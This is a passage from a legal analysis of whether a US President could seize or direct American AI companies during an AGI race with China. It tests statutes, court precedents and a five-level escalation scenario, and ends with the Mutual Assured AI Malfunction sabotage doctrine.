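The memo is probably the best precedent for a President who wants to fill a gap in the law during a rivalry. It concerned a new kind of strategic asset, came before the United States entered the war, and relied on the President's own view of national security. But it dealt with messages crossing the border, where the government has always had more power, and nobody tested it in court. Congress passed the wire provision seven months later, after Pearl Harbor. Fahy wrote the memo eleven years before the steel case, and his reasoning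 would be much harder to defend now.

Presidents have also cited the Constitution when they had a statute to rely on. In 1944 Roosevelt ordered the seizure of two radio-tube plants in Kentucky because of a labor dispute. His order, quoted in *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (W.D. Ky. 1944), invoked "the Constitution and laws of the United States", including the draft act of 1940. Lawyers include such language partly in case a judge finds that the statute does not apply. An order against an AI company would probably include similar language, which would matter only if the statutory argument failed.

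For an AI company, that could happen if the President wanted to take its model weights even though it had not refused an order, combine its researchers with a competitor's, or act immediately when section 3816 would make him wait 60 days. Truman faced similar obstacles in 1952. A President would be most tempted to say that the country was effectively at war when he faced such obstacles.

The President would probably lose in court in these circumstances. In the steel case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated Congress's refusal to grant seizure power as a reason to rule against Truman. The conditions in these statutes would help an AI company make the same argument, because Congress has considered when a President may take a plant and has allowed it only after a company refuses or fails to fill an order.

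The argument would be weaker for model weights, because Congress wrote these laws before anyone had to decide whether software counted as a product or an article. A President could say that Congress had never addressed the subject and that he was acting in Jackson's zone of twilight. A judge might agree and still rule for the company, because the power to take private property would have to come from a statute or the Constitution.

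In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. As that opinion spreads, presidents will probably stretch existing statutes before they claim inherent power to act without them. The most likely legal fight is over whether a model is a "product" or whether tension with China is a "threat of war".

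## An AGI race with China tested at five levels of conflict

The five hypothetical situations below escalate from pure competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, to a deadly attack. In each one, the President wants control of an American AI company and Congress has passed no new law. From the second situation on, everyone accepts that the Chinese government was responsible, although that might be hard to establish in a real crisis.

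1. A Chinese developer is months from AGI, and nothing hostile has happened.
2. Chinese agents steal the weights of an American company's best model.
3. A Chinese cyberattack disables an American AI data center, and nobody is hurt.
4. China announces a quarantine of Taiwan and stops ships carrying AI chips, without firing on American forces.
5. A Chinese strike on a data center in the United States kills people who work there.

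In the table, "disputed" means that a competent lawyer could argue either side and that no court has settled the point.

| Trigger | 1. Race | 2. Theft | 3. Cyberattack | 4. Quarantine | 5. Deadly strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional war, or an attack the President may repel | Not met | Not met | Disputed | Not met | Met |
| Hostilities under the War Powers Resolution | Not met | Not met | Not met | Disputed | Met |
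| Alien Enemies Act | Not met | Not met | Disputed | Not met | Met |
| IEEPA emergency | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| IEEPA confiscation | Not met | Not met | Disputed | Not met | Met |
| Threat of war (section 606, wire facilities) | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Met | Met |
| War imminent (section 4882, military orders) | Not met | Not met | Disputed | Disputed | Met |
| Resulting power over an American AI company | Its foreign dealings; perhaps wire facilities | Its foreign dealings; perhaps wire facilities | Its foreign dealings; perhaps wire facilities and military orders | Its foreign dealings and wire facilities; perhaps military orders | Its foreign dealings, wire facilities, military orders, and plants that refuse them |

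No trigger, even at level 5, lets the President take ownership of a company or merge it with a competitor.

The Defense Production Act is missing from the table because it has no war trigger. While the Act is in force, a President can place priority orders at level 1 as easily as at level 5. A legal analysis in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) pointed out during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that what he could get from an AI company depends on what he demands.

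### A race and a theft

A President could declare an IEEPA emergency at any of the five levels. The statute requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and a court would be unlikely to reject his view that a Chinese AGI was one. He could then restrict an American company's dealings with foreign investors, customers and suppliers, if he could connect the restrictions to the threat. A company that raises money abroad and buys chips made in Taiwan might make large concessions to avoid those restrictions. But the President could not use IEEPA to make it hand over its model or share its researchers with another American company.

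The disputed entry at level 1 concerns section 606, which lets the President take over wire communication facilities after proclaiming a threat of war. A faster competitor is not a threat of war, but the President could argue that the race makes war likely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe how a country that seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI might be attacked first by rivals who feared for their survival. They are mainly worried about attacks on the United States, which has the better chance of gaining that power first, and they note that researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

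A judge would have good reason to want more specific evidence, such as signs that China was preparing an attack. Otherwise section 606 would have been available throughout the Cold War, when each side feared the other's next weapon. But some judges would defer to the President's prediction.

The theft at level 2 could shift the balance of power, but only damage counts under the effects-based test, and a copied model still works. The government has also treated large-scale theft as less than war for years. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that Chinese labs were using "distillation attacks" at scale, in which a lab sends a model many questions and trains a competing model on the answers. He called this "the mass IP theft of the AI age" and complained that the administration had recognized the problem without acting on it.

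Feith wanted tighter export controls and a bill under which the government would identify foreign actors who copy American models and warn the models' owners. That bill would help a company whose model was stolen, whereas a President who used the theft as grounds to take over the company would be acting against the victim. He could reasonably argue that the company had failed to protect something vital to the country, which is a good reason for Congress to impose security rules but doesn't make the theft an attack.

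### A disabled data center

Whether the level 3 cyberattack is an attack in the constitutional sense depends on the damage it did. If malicious code shut down the cooling system and ruined thousands of chips, the attack would resemble bombing an empty building, but if engineers restored service the next morning, it would be closer to vandalism.

*Cybersecurity Law* (2022) relies on the *Prize Cases* to argue that the President could "launch a cyber war" after an attack on power grids, gas pipelines or internet networks. This broad reading stretches a decision about armies and blockades quite far, although lives do depend on power grids and pipelines. An attack on a single company's data center would be a weaker case unless hospitals or the armed forces were relying on it. The dispute may matter little in practice, because Congress has already authorized the military to disrupt some Chinese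 cyber campaigns in foreign networks.

The War Powers Resolution would not yet apply, since it concerns American forces and the President has not sent any. Whether the Alien Enemies Act would apply is disputed, because the Fifth Circuit panel left some room for modern forms of attack and two judges on that court would have let the President decide. Either way, the act applies to people, not companies.

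IEEPA confiscation is a closer question. The clause applies when the country is in "armed" hostilities or "has been attacked", and it doesn't specify that the attack must be armed, so a President could argue that a destructive cyberattack is enough. But Congress added the clause within weeks of the September 11 attacks, so it probably had violence in mind. If the argument succeeded, the President could confiscate the property of the foreigners responsible, which might include a Chinese state fund's shares in an American AI company. Those shares would give the US government a minority stake at most.

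### A quarantine of Taiwan

China would have a legal reason to call an operation against Taiwan a "quarantine" instead of a "blockade", which OLC has described as "a belligerent act". According to Just Security, President Kennedy likewise called his naval operation around Cuba in 1962 a quarantine, and President George H. W. Bush avoided the word "blockade" for operations against Iraq in 1990. Renaming a blockade would not make it peaceful. But the United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, so a blockade of the island would not by itself put the United States at war.

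If the President sent warships to escort the chip carriers, lawyers would disagree about whether the escort counted as hostilities. It would probably fit the House committee's 1973 definition, but perhaps not the State Department's narrower one of 1975. The Iran war does not settle this question, because American and Iranian forces had already exchanged fire, while at level 4 nobody has fired on Americans.

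The quarantine might change the AI race more than the theft or the cyberattack. Feith cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Much of the American advantage depends on factories in Taiwan, so China could badly damage that advantage without attacking American territory.

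Section 606 would be easier to use here than at level 3, even though no one has attacked the United States, because a confrontation between two nuclear powers over Taiwan is a threat of war in the ordinary sense. The President could take over data centers that count as wire communication facilities. If war became imminent, he could also place compulsory military orders under section 4882, such as requiring a cloud company to give the armed forces first use of its remaining chips.

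### A strike that kills people

At level 5 the President could use force in defense without waiting for Congress, even though the building belonged to a private company. Beijing might not have seen it as private. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a commercial AI lab, as an extension of American state power. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the question of whether AI companies and scientists could be lawful targets in a war if armed forces relied on their work. The answer would affect whether China had committed a war crime, but not the President's right to respond.

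The strike would also satisfy the Alien Enemies Act. After the raid on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt proclaimed that Japan had invaded American territory, although no Japanese troops had landed in Hawaii. The War Powers Resolution would begin to limit the President once he sent forces to fight.

His power at home would grow much less. Soldiers could clear and guard the damaged site. In an emergency, they might also take nearby generators if the government paid for them, as the Supreme Court accepted for river steamers in *United States v. Russell*. The President could use the two plant and communications statutes under their usual conditions. But if he wanted to combine the country's AI companies into one project, he would face the same obstacle as Truman, even though Truman was fighting a much larger war. After a deadly strike, he could probably get a statute from Congress within days.

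### The case for acting before a shot

At level 1, a President's lawyers would do best to begin with the framers' reason for letting him repel sudden attacks, which was that waiting for Congress could be fatal. In 1787 an enemy had to send ships and soldiers to conquer a country, so danger and force arrived at about the same time. AGI might separate the two. Suppose a Chinese system could locate American missile submarines, disable command networks and design defenses against whatever missiles were left. Beijing could then dictate terms without firing. The last chance to prevent this would come before any attack, so a President who had to wait for one would act too late.

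Writers on AI call this a "decisive strategic advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. The paper opposes the race but explains the reasoning behind it fairly. On that reasoning, AGI could automate most labor, and large groups of AGI systems could speed up research and economic growth, which would produce military superiority. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects similar predictions, including new weapons of mass destruction and machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the advantage would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons.

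These are claims about strategy, and deriving presidential power from them requires a further argument. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* comes closest to making it. The article claims an "inherent emergency power of the president" over AI and compares it to taking the Manhattan Project out of private hands. It proposes an executive order that would require reports to Congress and expire after a year unless renewed on national security grounds. It distinguishes this proposal from the outright nationalization that the Supreme Court stopped in the steel case.

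A temporary order with reports to Congress is easier to defend than a seizure, but it would still impose duties on private companies without a statute. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also weak because the government ran that project itself, during a declared war.

The better precedent for acting early against a foreign danger is probably OLC's 2002 opinion on Iraq, *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law*. OLC advised that the President could use force against Iraq and that the scale of harm from weapons of mass destruction was relevant to whether a threat was imminent. A lawyer could make the same argument about AGI. But OLC was discussing military action abroad, and Congress authorized that war the same month. The opinion has also drawn lasting criticism, and a draft resolution in Executive Functions' *A Different Way for Congress to Confront the President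 on War Powers* would have Congress reject it by name and declare that the President's duty to protect the country does not cover "any and all uses of force" he thinks necessary.

### Forecasts, limits and time

The decisive advantage is still a forecast. Patell and Guest think it is "not at all clear" that one is possible, because the leading country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. If its rival has nuclear weapons, even a few surviving missiles could cause more harm than that.

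Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a small lead might not be enough to dominate a rival. If AI progress is divided into numbered capability levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Large leads may be hard to keep because rivals can steal model weights, copy models through distillation or sabotage the leader. Very rapid AI self-improvement might open a large gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems. They do not consider these points conclusive, and fast AI progress since 2025 is a reason not to rely on them too heavily.

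A President could fairly answer that every decision to stop an attack before it lands involves a prediction. In *Martin v. Mott*, the Supreme Court let the President judge whether an invasion was imminent. But that prediction was that an enemy would use force. At level 1, he would also have to predict that the Chinese developer will succeed, that its system will overpower American defenses, that the lead will last and that Beijing will use it to coerce the United States. If he had good evidence that China was about to use such a system to disable the American nuclear deterrent, that would look like an imminent attack, and he would not need to wait for it to begin.

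Even then, taking over an American company would be a strange way to repel the attack, because the company is not the attacker and the Chinese developer would be free to continue. The President would be trying to improve American production, as Truman was in 1952.

The argument is also hard to limit. In the mid-1980s Japanese companies took the lead in making semiconductors, and in 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that dependence on foreign chips endangered American weapons. Although Japan was an ally, a President could have said that losing this race put the country's survival at risk. The government instead helped fund SEMATECH, a research consortium in which 14 American chip companies paid half of a $200 million annual budget and the Pentagon paid the rest. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* uses SEMATECH as a model for AI. The article calls AGI "a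 matter of supreme national interest", but it proposes a consortium with a private-sector majority on its board and a vote in Congress every five years on whether to continue it. So one can believe the race is vital without thinking the President must seize anything.

A defender could limit the claim to technologies that would destroy the country's ability to retaliate. That would exclude Japanese memory chips and probably Sputnik. The limit is sensible, but the President would decide whether a technology met it, using secret intelligence that a court might never see. The executive branch has a poor record on such limits. Jack Goldsmith writes in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* that "there are only political constraints" on presidential uses of force.

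Congress can also act quickly when the facts are clear. It voted for war less than 24 hours after the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor, as the Cato Institute points out, and it would have much more time if a Chinese developer were months from AGI. Congress was already considering AI bills in June 2026, when Feith described six on subjects such as chip smuggling, remote access to American chips and model theft. The commentary in CAFE draws the natural conclusion that "if we're truly at war, we should declare it."

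This reply is weaker if Congress cannot agree on what is happening. Everyone could see what Japan had done, but members would argue over secret estimates of a Chinese model's abilities. A minority in the Senate could also block a bill by filibuster. Anderson thinks the incoming Democratic majorities will face that problem when they try to end the Iran war. But disagreement in Congress may reflect real doubt about the danger, which would be a poor reason to let the president decide alone.

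If the President acts first, Congress may also find it very hard to stop him. The New Republic article cites Congress's power to override his order as reassurance, but he could veto any attempt to use it.

Patell and Guest include war powers among the institutions through which the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them. If a President could claim those powers alone, based on a forecast, China would have another reason to fear an American lead, and perhaps to attack before the United States gained it.

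### When the United States sabotages a Chinese project

Now suppose the President responds to level 1 by attacking the Chinese developer and leaving American companies alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterring countries with the threat of such attacks. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no country would try to dominate the others with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. Those rivals could begin with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centers.

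IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the proposal's prediction from its recommendation. The proposal predicts that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because China would threaten or carry out sabotage, and it recommends that the two countries advance slowly and together under that threat. A follow-up essay, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defends the prediction by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead.

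Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that the nuclear comparison holds, partly because a missile launch is easy to recognize, while a training run looks much the same from outside whether it will produce a slightly better chatbot or a strategic weapon. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* finds no clear agreement on red lines for AI or on how dangerous an attack on AI infrastructure would be. A country might therefore sabotage a project that posed no threat, or treat limited sabotage as the start of a war.

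The mildest option would be to corrupt the Chinese developer's training data. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concludes that such "data poisoning" is unlikely to be a use of force under international law. By the same reasoning, if China poisoned an American company's data, the President would have no attack to repel.

A missile strike on the data center would plainly be a use of force, and self-defense would require an actual or imminent armed attack by China. In April 2026 the State Department partly avoided this requirement with Iran by calling the American campaign "only the latest round" of an ongoing conflict, according to the memorandum in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). One of the campaign's aims, ensuring that Iran never acquired nuclear weapons, resembles the aim of stopping a Chinese AGI, but the United States has no ongoing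 armed conflict with China to rely on.

Under American law, the President would need Congress's approval if the expected fighting amounted to war. In 2014 the Justice Department approved airstrikes on the Islamic State partly because it did not expect them to reach that level. It would be much harder to predict that bombing a nuclear power's most valuable laboratory would stay below that level, especially if the United States bombed it because China considered it vital.

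If China then struck an American data center and killed people, the facts would match level 5 except that the United States had acted first. The President could still defend the country, since the employees inside would be in the same danger whoever began the fighting. But he would have a much weaker claim to expand the war without Congress, because he would have started the fighting by bombing the laboratory. JURIST's *The Constitutionality of Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025) quotes the passage of the *Prize Cases* in which the President "does not initiate the war, but is bound to accept the challenge".

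Congress has objected to this kind of maneuver before. In 1846 President James Polk sent troops into territory that Mexico also claimed. After Mexican forces attacked them, he told Congress that a war already existed, and Congress voted to fight. In January 1848 the House narrowly approved a statement that Polk had begun the war "unnecessarily and unconstitutionally", but by then the United States had nearly won.

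Even a war the President provoked would not give him constitutional power to seize AI companies. Jackson warned in the steel case against letting presidents gain power at home by sending troops abroad, and his warning applies at least as well to sabotage. In a February 2026 opinion on tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA, Chief Justice John Roberts echoed Jackson's related remark that emergency powers "kindle emergencies", according to Raw Story's *Supreme Court justice's dire 1952 warning has come true*.

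The statutes offer less protection against a President who creates the threat himself, since neither section 606 nor section 4882 excludes a war that he has provoked. He could secretly order sabotage, wait for China to threaten retaliation, and truthfully proclaim a threat of war. He could then take over an American data center that counted as a wire communication facility.

The company could argue that Congress never meant to reward a President for causing the danger, but the statute's text would offer little support, and the company might not know about the sabotage. Its better arguments would be that its data center was not a wire facility, that it had not refused a valid order, or that the government had to pay for what it used.
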